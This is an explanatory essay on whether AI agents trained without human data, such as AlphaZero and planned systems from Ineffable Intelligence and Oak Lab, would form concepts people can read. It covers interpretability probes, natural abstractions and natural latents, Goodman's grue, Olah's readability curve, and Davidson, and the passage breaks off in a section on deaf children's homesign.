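# Would agents trained without human data form concepts humans can read?

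## What does it mean to learn without human data, and what is a readable concept?

In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a game-playing program. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no records of human play and no opening books. It became stronger than any person by playing against itself, and the same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Machines had beaten the best human players before, but early chess engines relied on human knowledge of the game (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*).

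That makes AlphaZero the standard example of learning without human data, meaning text, labels, demonstrations or preferences produced by people and used in training. Chess players think in terms of pins, passed pawns and king safety. A program trained without human games might form the same concepts because they help it win, or it might represent the board in a way no player would recognise. The difference matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, because most of that work looks for concepts people already have. This search seems most likely to fall short in systems trained without human data.

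### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability p for each legal move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. Before training, both outputs are noise.

The search explores possible continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have led to good values so far, as well as moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position to update the values of the moves that led there. After several hundred repetitions, the search has visited some first moves from the current position far more often than others. Each move's share of these visits becomes its probability in a new set, π, which is usually better than p because it includes the results of looking ahead.

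The program picks its move according to π, plays on to the end, and records the result z as 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The sum over the legal moves a pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) A better network improves the next search, and the loop runs for tens of millions of games.

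The formula doesn't reward the network for being intelligible. The loop also spreads AlphaZero's knowledge across the network and the search, since a plan may appear only once the search has worked through a sequence of moves. Schut and colleagues therefore analyse the two together.

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin put AlphaGo Zero above 5,000 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with about 3,700 for AlphaGo, and credit the removal of human training for the jump. DeepMind also redesigned the network at the same time, so the gap overstates the effect of dropping the human games. Still, AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need human games to become stronger than AlphaGo.

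### How people still get in

People can influence a learner through text, labels (including preferences, where a person marks which of two answers is better), and demonstrations to copy. AlphaZero's training used none of these, but people still chose its task and reward and designed its architecture, the layout of the network. People invented chess and decided that checkmate wins. DeepMind's engineers built a network whose layers treat the board as a grid, which gives it an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some answers over others when the data leave several open. If AlphaZero has a concept of king safety, that is partly because people designed a game in which the king's safety decides who wins.

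Four kinds of system differ in how many of these routes stay open.

| System | Text | Labels and preferences | Demonstrations | Task and reward | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Open | Usually open | Open | Open | Open |
| Language model with further reinforcement learning | Open, from earlier training | Often open | Open, from earlier training | Open | Open |
| Self-play game system of AlphaZero's kind | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
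| Agents that invent signals | Usually closed | Sometimes open | Usually closed | Open | Open |

A language model learns by predicting human writing, so it absorbs human concepts. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to obtain a reward, can then push the model towards whatever gets right answers, but the model starts from those concepts. Agents that invent signals are usually small networks that play a guessing game. One agent sees an object and sends symbols that mean nothing at first. Another has to pick out the object, and both earn a reward if it guesses right. The "sometimes open" entry for these agents covers experiments in which they see pictures through a vision network already trained on human labels.

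Many systems learn from both human data and data they generate themselves. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more. AlphaProof therefore produced about 99.9% of the proofs itself, but that share is a poor guide to where its concepts came from, because the human proofs came first and could have shaped all the later ones. Humans also invented the formal language it writes in.

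Human influence is hardest to remove from rewards. Silver and Sutton want to replace human judgments of an agent's actions with "grounded" rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. Their examples include a user's heart rate, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and a student's exam results. These signals involve very different amounts of human thought. A carbon dioxide reading contains almost none, while an agent that learns to raise marks in a Spanish exam has to deal with an entire human language. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are "not exact opposites", because a dog learns only from experience, but people are part of what it experiences. At a talk in Heidelberg, reported by Physics World, Silver showed a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down, which he offered as a different picture of how a system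 might learn. People are usually part of a baby's experience too, since most babies who play like this also have adults talking to them.

### Two definitions of a concept

One way to define a concept is as a function on inputs. The concept "White has both bishops" takes a chess position and returns 1 or 0, and "material advantage" takes a position and returns a number. This definition is precise and easy to test, since anyone who can compute the function can label positions with it. But it is far too broad, because it also includes functions no player has any use for, such as "the number of pawns on the board is prime."

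Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". Knowledge is information that helps solve a task, and a unit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who understands the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds and can teach it to someone else, who will then do the same. The researchers test a concept by teaching it to a second agent. If that agent then does better at the task, the concept was useful and complete in itself. To make the concept minimal, they look for the direction in the network's internal activity that meets the concept's requirements with the smallest sum of absolute values across its entries, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

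Defining a concept as a function specifies exactly which inputs it covers, and defining it as a unit of knowledge excludes cases like a prime number of pawns. Together they give a workable definition of a concept as a distinction that a learner represents and can use to solve a task. Such a concept need not have a name or be known to any human. The second agent in Schut and colleagues' transfer test was another AI system, so passing the test does not show that a person could learn the concept. They tested human players separately, and four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples.

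### Already human, teachable, or beyond anyone

Schut and colleagues picture what people know as a set H and what a machine knows as a set M. The overlap holds what both know. H − M holds what only people know, and M − H what only the machine knows. For the question of readability M − H needs dividing again, which gives three grades of concept in a learner:

- **Already human.** People have the concept, and usually a name for it. A network that tracks material advantage has a concept of this grade.
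- **New but teachable.** No person had the concept before, but someone can learn it from examples, explanation or practice.
- **Beyond anyone's learning.** No amount of teaching would give a person the concept.

Concepts of the first two grades are readable. Concepts of the last two are alien, meaning they match no existing human concept. Calling a concept alien is therefore different from calling it unreadable, though people arguing about AI that treats the world in non-human ways often confuse the two.

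Which concepts people can read changes over time. Silver and Sutton note that people once explained physical problems through animism, later through theism, and later still through Newtonian and then quantum mechanics. Newton's concept of force would have been new but teachable to someone living a thousand years ago, and today it is school physics. Readability also depends on the reader, since a beginner might learn nothing from chess positions that could teach a grandmaster a new concept. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because new chess concepts might lie just within reach of the strongest players, and because such players can generalise from examples without a new vocabulary.

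The two alien grades are also not equally easy to establish. One successful lesson shows that a concept is teachable, but a failed lesson could mean that the concept is beyond people, or that the teacher chose bad examples or gave up too early. Claims about the last grade therefore rest mostly on argument. The forum post *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) says that superintelligence may be bounded in its complexity, or may scale to levels that people cannot understand. Its example of the bounded case is chess, since "you can watch AlphaZero's games and nod along". That seems right about the moves, but people show that they have a concept by producing the next move of a plan, and a spectator can follow every move without being able to do that.

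Move 37 of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is the usual example of knowledge that only a machine has. It surprised both Lee and the commentators. Davidmanheim leaves open whether the move was beyond Go experts or belonged to a new style that they have since learned to follow. AlphaGo had trained on human games before it trained by playing itself, so a learner can surprise people even when it has learned from human data.

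### Decoding a concept and using it

To find out whether a network has a given concept, researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. They show the network thousands of chess positions, record its activity on each as a list of numbers h, and label each position by hand or by program, for instance with whether White has both bishops. The probe then learns to predict the label from the list. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, w·h + b. If the probe predicts well on positions it has not seen before, the concept is decodable from the network's activity. McGrath and colleagues used probes in 2022 to show that human chess concepts are decodable in AlphaZero.

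A probe can find a concept in a network's activity even if the network never uses it. The board shows where the bishops are, so a probe for the bishop pair can succeed on a network that only keeps a copy of the board, even if the bishop pair never affects a move. Researchers can run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, and count only what training added. Better evidence comes from changing the activity along the direction the probe found and checking whether the network's moves or values change as they should. Schut and colleagues describe establishing such a causal link as non-trivial and still a research topic. They also cite work in which different sets of example inputs for the same probe led to inconsistent conclusions.

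Probes can also find only what the researcher thought to label, a limit that matters more here than in most interpretability work. A probe can confirm that a concept of the already-human grade is present, but it can't discover an alien one.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a network without listing them in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a combination of features, chosen from a stock of perhaps many thousands, and to rebuild the original activity from them. Training penalises it for rebuilding errors and for using many features at once, so each feature tends to switch on for a narrow family of inputs. A researcher then looks at those inputs and tries to say what they have in common.

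That last step reintroduces human concepts. If the researcher can find no common thread, the feature may be an alien concept, or it may be an artefact of the autoencoder with no role in the network. The intervention test applies to features as well as probes.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Until recently, all this concerned board games and small experiments. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton argued that human data was running out as a source of progress and agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Both have since started companies to build such agents.

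Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September had added six more "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). As of June it had no product, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). It aims to build a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience. In a statement published in UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence and Google Cloud partner on new frontier AI lab* (2026), Silver speaks of making "first contact" with superintelligence. The fullest account of the plan comes from Huang and Lin, whose firm, Sequoia Capital, co-led the funding round and so has a financial interest in the company. They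 say the system will not use pre-training or imitation. They expect it to "rediscover and then transcend" human language, science and mathematics, and to design things people have no words for.

The system would share concepts with people if it rediscovered theirs, but transcending them would give it alien concepts. Huang and Lin do not say whether people could learn these alien concepts or how anyone would find out. They also describe "a world built to teach it", so its builders would have considerable influence over what there is to learn.

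Oak Lab, the Toronto company Sutton started with his former student Khurram Javed, differs on this last point. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" and set out what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep revising its approximations for as long as it runs. In Sutton's earlier design, *The Oak Architecture*, an agent continually makes its own abstractions. It constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, then learns to carry out the subtask and to plan with the result. This could make such an agent easier to read, because each abstraction would come with a task it serves. But the stock of abstractions would keep changing, so a probe fitted one month might be out of date by the next.

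Silver and Sutton say little in their 2025 essay about whether people will understand what these systems learn. They acknowledge that systems that learn less from people and think less like them may be "harder to interpret". They expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, perhaps in continuous or symbolic codes of their own. Against the risks, they set three safety benefits. Agents can adapt to changed circumstances, people can correct rewards as they go, and physical experiments are slow. None of these would make an agent's concepts easier to read. Yet they point out that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go, so at least some people were almost certainly able to learn from them.

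## Does the world push every capable learner toward the same concepts?

People may have been able to learn from AlphaZero only because chess is a small world that they already knew well. Some researchers see a more general reason. They think the world itself favours certain concepts, so any learner that gets good enough at predicting and acting will form them, with or without human teachers. If so, most concepts in a system trained without human data would be ones people already have. Others think a learner's concepts depend mainly on its senses, limits and goals, so a learner unlike people would form different ones. The arguments on both sides are mostly thought experiments, plus one theorem.

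### Minsky's aliens

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made an early argument for convergence in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that people could talk to intelligent aliens, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate, and gave two reasons.

He called the first "economics". Every mind has limited space, time and materials, and to manage them it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that stored whole scenes would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing the scene into objects makes some of those subsets predictable.

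The second reason was "sparseness", meaning that some ideas have no similar alternatives that could do the same job. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow ran Turing machines, which are simple formal computers that follow a finite set of rules, in order, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that any other way of counting must be far more complicated, so a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

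Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If 139 and 145 are treated as the same number, then 6 has to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting sheep. If someone instead leaves out the number 4 and lets 2 plus 2 make 5, every other number has to shift too, and the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

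Minsky called these arguments "very weak". The search covered only a few thousand machines of one type, and neural networks don't learn by trying out programs from shortest to longest. Counting still seems a good candidate for a concept that any capable learner would form if its task required it. The case is much weaker for concepts other than number. Minsky expected sparseness to extend to some ideas about objects, causes and trade, but conceded that it must fail at some point, because complicated things allow many variations. He also warned that people can't tell by introspection which of their ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes a great deal of machinery in the brain.

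### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has turned the same intuition into a research programme. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads many kinds of capable learner to use the same summaries of it. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system takes many fewer numbers to describe than the system itself, and that these short descriptions are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same concepts. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a driver needs only a few, such as those describing its shape and how it turns.

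Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of the research, is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. Only the quantities that collisions can't change remain useful for prediction: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict with these same few quantities. So would an agent that cares only about where one particular molecule will be in a minute, because no other measurement would help.

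The example is persuasive because it barely involves minds. But a gas has unusually simple physics, and most things people have concepts for, such as furniture, marriage or a weak pawn in chess, aren't much like one.

Readability depends heavily on whether people use the favoured summaries. Capable machines could all converge on the same concepts, and people might share only some of them. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between trained networks as evidence of convergence, though *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the measurements and reads the shared categories as useful compressions. *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that learners converge from a better-developed mathematical claim about what they converge on.

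### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another agent's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a variable in the agent's model that nobody observes directly, as a doctor explains a fever and a rash by an infection. Alice's latent is called A and Bob's is called B.

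Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: for anyone who knows A, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols,

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A)

The second is redundancy: either part alone is enough to reveal A. That means there are two functions, f and g, with

A = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

Bob's latent has to satisfy only mediation. If Alice and Bob also assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, then A is a function of B, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's. The argument is short:

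1. Alice can compute A from X₁, using f, or from X₂, using g, and the two answers always match. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so in his model they always match too.
2. Suppose B has some particular value b. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are f(X₁) and g(X₂).
3. Take any value u that A could have, and let p be the probability that f(X₁) equals u, given b. Because f(X₁) and g(X₂) always match, the probability that both equal u is also p. Because they are independent, it is p × p.
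4. So p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1.
5. Given b, then, A has one value with certainty. The same holds for every value of B, which is what it means for A to be a function of B.

Put less formally, everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and A is something they have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing it again, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

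### A coin with one of two biases

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Someone draws a coin and flips it 101 times, then another 101 times. (An odd number prevents a tie between heads and tails in each batch.) The first batch of flips is X₁, the second is X₂, and Alice's latent is the kind of coin drawn.

Mediation holds exactly, because once Alice knows the kind of coin, she learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Redundancy very nearly holds. A batch with h heads and t tails favours the 0.7 coin over the 0.3 coin by a factor of (7/3) to the power h − t. A typical batch from the 0.7 coin has 71 heads and 30 tails, which gives odds of about a quadrillion to one. If Alice guesses the coin from the majority of a batch, she is wrong about 13 times in a million.

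Bob's latent is the number of heads in the first batch, rather than the kind of coin. This satisfies mediation because the order of the heads has no bearing on the second batch. Alice's latent is easy to recover from Bob's, since 51 or more heads means the 0.7 coin and 50 or fewer means the 0.3 coin. Alice's latent would also be recoverable if Bob instead tracked the kind of coin together with the day of the week.

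The guarantee is only approximate because redundancy holds only approximately. Before any flips, Alice's uncertainty about the coin is one bit, the amount in a single fair yes-or-no question. After one batch, about 0.00006 bits remain on average. The theorem limits the uncertainty that Bob's latent leaves about Alice's to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so any mediating latent Bob uses leaves at most about 0.00012 bits.

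The guarantee no longer holds if they swap, so that Alice uses the number of heads in the first batch and Bob uses the kind of coin. Bob knows it is a 0.7 coin and can guess that Alice saw about 71 heads, give or take 5, but he can't tell whether she saw 68 or 74. Her latent still satisfies mediation, but nobody could determine it from the second batch.

In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, each batch has 1,000 flips, and the summary records which side came up more often. When the bias is close to one half, the two batches sometimes disagree. This makes the redundancy error about 0.058 bits and weakens the guarantee to 0.12 bits, even though the batches are ten times as long. Two well-separated kinds of coin give a much cleaner concept than a smooth range of biases.

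### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem's biggest assumption is that the two agents already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, even if they disagree about other things. But a machine is most interesting where it predicts better than people do. AlphaZero, for example, judges some positions better than any grandmaster, and the theorem offers no guarantee for those positions.

What the theorem implies also depends on who is Alice and who is Bob. If people are Alice and a machine is Bob, it implies that a natural human concept is recoverable from the machine's latents. The machine may also have any number of concepts that people lack, as Bob did when he counted heads. The theorem therefore supports finding concepts people already have in machines, but it doesn't show that people could read the machine's other concepts.

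Even where a translation exists, a person may not be able to follow it, because the theorem puts no limit on its length. Bob might store the kind of coin in a scrambled code, or in a pattern so intricate that the rule for reading it would be too long for anyone to follow. A would still be a function of B in the mathematical sense, but no person could use that function, so Bob's concept would not be readable.

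Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity is determined by each observation alone and makes the two independent once it is known. Where one does exist, Wentworth and Lorell think many learners will use it, for two reasons. It is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, which should suit a system that can pass along little information. It is also the largest that every observation reveals, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer both reasons as intuitions, without proof. In *The Plan*, Wentworth adds that natural latents specify what information has to be passed around but give much less detail about how a learner would represent it. He says it is a wide-open question how networks store the structure of their environment.

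### Grue

The best-known philosophical objection to natural concepts comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which introduced the word "grue". With 2050 as the cut-off, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after 2050.

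Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make the concept artificial, because which concepts look artificial depends on which words you start with. He added a partner, "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green, as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

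Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was that people are entitled to expect more green emeralds because they have used "green" successfully in so many past predictions. A learner without human data doesn't have that history, so its preference for green would have to come from its inductive bias or its senses. A camera responds to wavelength, so a network that gets its input from a camera can easily detect green but would also need a clock to detect grue. This is partly because light doesn't change its behaviour in 2050 and partly because of how engineers built the camera.

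Minsky's sparseness could supply a different answer. He considered two people whose meanings for "green" and "blue" are secretly swapped. He thought this unlikely because one meaning would be vastly more complicated than the other, and both people would build the simpler one first. To use this argument against grue, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't already favour our vocabulary. The length of a computer program comes closest, but it depends on the programming language. Changing the language can alter lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than the difference in length between the programs for green and grue.

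The natural latents theorem deals with half of the problem, because it applies only to learners who make the same predictions. A speaker of the grue language who thinks emeralds examined after 2050 will be bleen expects green stones, like everyone else, and a translation needs only one clause about the date. But a speaker who thinks they will be grue expects blue stones. The theorem doesn't apply to that speaker, and no observation before 2050 could correct the prediction.

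### Two players on a board of 36 pixels

Goodman's puzzle concerns learners with the same evidence. A 2024 forum post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, lists ways that learners themselves can differ, and argues that when they converge, it is almost always because they were alike to begin with. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue, and a spider would not form a concept of Bulgaria even if it were taught Bulgarian history.

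The post's main example is a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Then the grid resets to a random pattern.

One program that plays perfectly has 72 rules, two for each square: if the cursor is on this square and it is white, flip it, and if it is black, move on. A shorter program needs only four rules because it divides the squares into a top half and a bottom half. The player will probably come to use that distinction if training penalises long programs, but it may never do so if memory is unlimited.

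To isolate the effect of goals, the post adds a second player with the same view, memory and pressure to be brief. This player scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner 4 by 4 square, so it has no use for "top half" and should form "rim" and "centre" instead. The two players' concepts are independent. Each half of the grid, top and bottom, contains 10 rim squares and 8 centre squares, so knowing that a square is in the top half doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim.

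The example works, but natural abstractions would be hard to find in it. The pixels start out random and independent of one another, so they share no information for a natural latent to summarise. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. One commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. The first would then need "rim" and "centre" to predict what the second would do, because a learner in a world with other agents has to model their goals too.

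In the comments, Wentworth accepts one of the post's conditions, that the learners must live in mostly the same environment. He doesn't think they need similar senses, though the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once their science was good enough. He rejects the conditions about limits and goals outright. He says that if learners with different pressures and goals failed to converge, that would be one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis.

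His claim applies only if the pressures and goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. A very capable system could in principle do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take exponentially more computation or data. The claim doesn't cover either pixel player, because neither is close to general. It doesn't cover AlphaZero either, which is superhuman at a handful of games but can do nothing else. Unless someone fixes a measure of generality in advance, defenders could explain away any failure to converge by saying the system wasn't general enough. Wentworth does make one prediction that covers weaker systems. He expects natural abstractions to form a discrete list rather than a continuum of concepts that shade into one another, so narrow agents should use different selections from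 the same list.

The post and its critics also disagree about honeybees, which dance to tell each other where the flowers are. People don't have the bees' concepts by default. A defender of the hypothesis can point out that people learned them, but according to the post, this took years of study by researchers who had set out to understand bees. Both points are right, though they apply to different grades of concept. People could learn what the dance meant, but it was new to them, which counts against the idea that learners converge without trying.

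### Del Rivo and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect that advanced AI will have concepts unlike ours:

- There may be many good ways to divide up reality, and people's needs and brains settled on one of them.
- There may be more useful concepts than ours for a given task, in which case a system trained hard on that task will find them.
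- The truth about the world may itself be very strange, so that a system which models the world better will move further from human ideas.

Only the first of these is an argument against convergence, and the third assumes that convergence happens. If the world pushes every learner toward the truth, capable systems will come to share concepts that people don't have. Del Rivo illustrates this with a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and can't explain to anyone there how any of it works.

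Del Rivo expects some concepts to drift more than others. Concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, should stay the same, since there may be no better way to sort dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Physics has replaced its basic concepts several times since the Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Theoretical concepts are therefore likely to become alien, and so are specialised ones that only make sense given a purpose. The essay's example of a specialised concept is the pawn, which nobody would think of without chess. But people and AlphaZero play the same game and count the same things as winning, so shared chess concepts would be weak evidence that learners with different goals converge.

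Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, is often taken to hold the extreme version of this view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that one belief explains most of their disagreements, which is that Yudkowsky "basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis". He quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which describes an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10 to 20%. If he is, Wentworth thinks interpretability could never offer more than loose rules of thumb.

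Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is much milder. He expects an AI's concepts to have "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" where they only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more divergence in concepts about actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. For example, an AI might have nothing like human effort, and so no category for "easy to understand". He counts human values among the reflective concepts too. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about a separate question, whether anyone can reliably aim a trained system at a chosen goal.

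The 2022 passage was about GPT-3, a language model trained on human writing. If its concepts were that alien, a self-play system would be even less likely to share ours. The 2024 comment is more useful because it sorts concepts by what they depend on. It fits Del Rivo's sorting badly on electrons, which are a theoretical concept that Yudkowsky expects to find.

Later in the same discussion, Wentworth imagines, for the sake of argument, an AI that models the whole world, including people, as quantum fields. It can hold a conversation by working out which sounds from its loudspeaker lead to which results, without using any human concepts. Where its predictions matched people's, any human concept that is a natural latent would still be a function of its internal state. But the AI wouldn't have that concept in the sense used here, because it would never use the concept to solve anything.

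### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has a guess about how these views fit together as systems improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), describes it as a curve of readability against model strength. On this curve, very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper, and readability rises until about human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and readability falls.

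The evidence for the rising part of the curve is that stronger image classifiers have clearer concepts. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* mentions InceptionV1 and the older, weaker AlexNet, which is harder to interpret. But both networks learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so their concepts may have become more human as they got better at matching human labels. If so, the curve might not rise for a system trained without human labels. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, objected that nobody knew how these networks built their apparent concepts, and that the images that most strongly activate a given neuron often don't look like anything recognizable.

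The downward part of the curve was conjecture. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, Olah called his answer "wild speculation". He supposed that it had abstractions Go players lacked, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the concepts on the downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more and more work to absorb. On this reading, the curve falls through the new-but-teachable grade and may or may not reach concepts that no one can learn. Hubinger thought the fall might go away if people had AI systems to help them read the concepts.

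Filan also noted that Go players had learned a lot from the programs' moves but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. In chess, the four grandmasters have since learned from concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's network. That result fits Olah's reading of the slope, though four people and one game can't establish the slope's shape. It may also be wrong to place learners on a single line from weak to strong. AlphaZero is far above human level at chess but can't do most other things at all, and a learner doesn't have to form human concepts before it forms better ones.

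### Could a scheme of concepts be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the most extreme position in this debate, that a creature could have a conceptual scheme nobody could translate at all, makes no sense. People describe conceptual schemes as different ways of organising experience. Davidson proposed that two schemes differ only if speakers of one can't translate the other. He then asked what could show that a creature had a completely untranslatable scheme.

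If we could translate none of the creature's noises, however complicated, we would have no reason to regard them as language. Saying that its scheme fits the evidence as well as ours does wouldn't help, because a set of sentences that fits all the evidence is just a set of true sentences, and Davidson held that we can't understand what it is for a sentence to be true in a language apart from translating it into one we know. Partial failure of translation doesn't establish a different conceptual scheme either. To interpret anyone, a listener has to assume that the speaker is right about most ordinary things, and disagreements show up only against that background. If something still doesn't fit, the listener can attribute it to a different concept or to a different belief, and no fact settles which.

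Minsky reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. When asked whether storms and stones might be intelligent in their own way, he answered that it makes no sense to use the same word for their intelligence and ours if nobody can say how the two are alike.

Game-playing networks cast doubt on the first step of Davidson's argument, that a creature must speak before anyone can credit it with concepts. AlphaZero doesn't speak, but its results show that something in it tracks what matters on the board, and researchers can change its moves by altering its internal activity. Davidson could answer that this is skill and not thought, just as a heart pumps blood well without having any ideas about it. That may be right about thought, but it doesn't apply to concepts in the sense of distinctions that a learner represents and uses, which are what interpretability researchers need to read.

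His argument also allows for a system that shares nearly all our concepts but has a few that no person could learn. The argument doesn't limit how long a translation may be, either.

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that an AI whose concepts were completely foreign to ours couldn't use human books or equations and would have to build its science from nothing, which would be slow because experiments are slow. A system trained without human data starts in that position. But it still shares a world with the people studying it, and in chess that world includes the board, the rules and the result. Someone interpreting a chess network can start with positions where the network and a good player agree, then move on to others.

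## What do deaf children without a language around them invent?

Evidence from people who grew up without the usual exposure to human concepts would make the arguments about convergence easier to judge. Deliberately raising children that way would be unethical, but some deaf children come close where language is concerned. They can't hear the speech around them, and nobody they know uses a sign language, though they still watch people cook, argue and point at things. If these children come up with distinctions that existing languages also make, those distinctions don't have to be passed on through words.

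### How homesign arises

Most deaf children have hearing parents. *Homesign*, a research review by Goico and Horton (2023), cites estimates of 90 to 95% for the United States. When the main studies began there in the 1970s, educators often discouraged these parents from signing to their children, and sometimes from gesturing, because they thought it would hold back speech. Many of the children learned little speech anyway and communicated with their hands. Researchers call the gesture system such a child invents homesign. It has become rarer in the United States, where hospitals now test newborns' hearing, but it is still common elsewhere. Only about 5% of deaf children in Nicaragua go to school, according to an estimate in Quam (2024), *Pragmatic Usage and Event Representation in Nicaraguan Homesign Systems*, and most deaf people there are homesigners.

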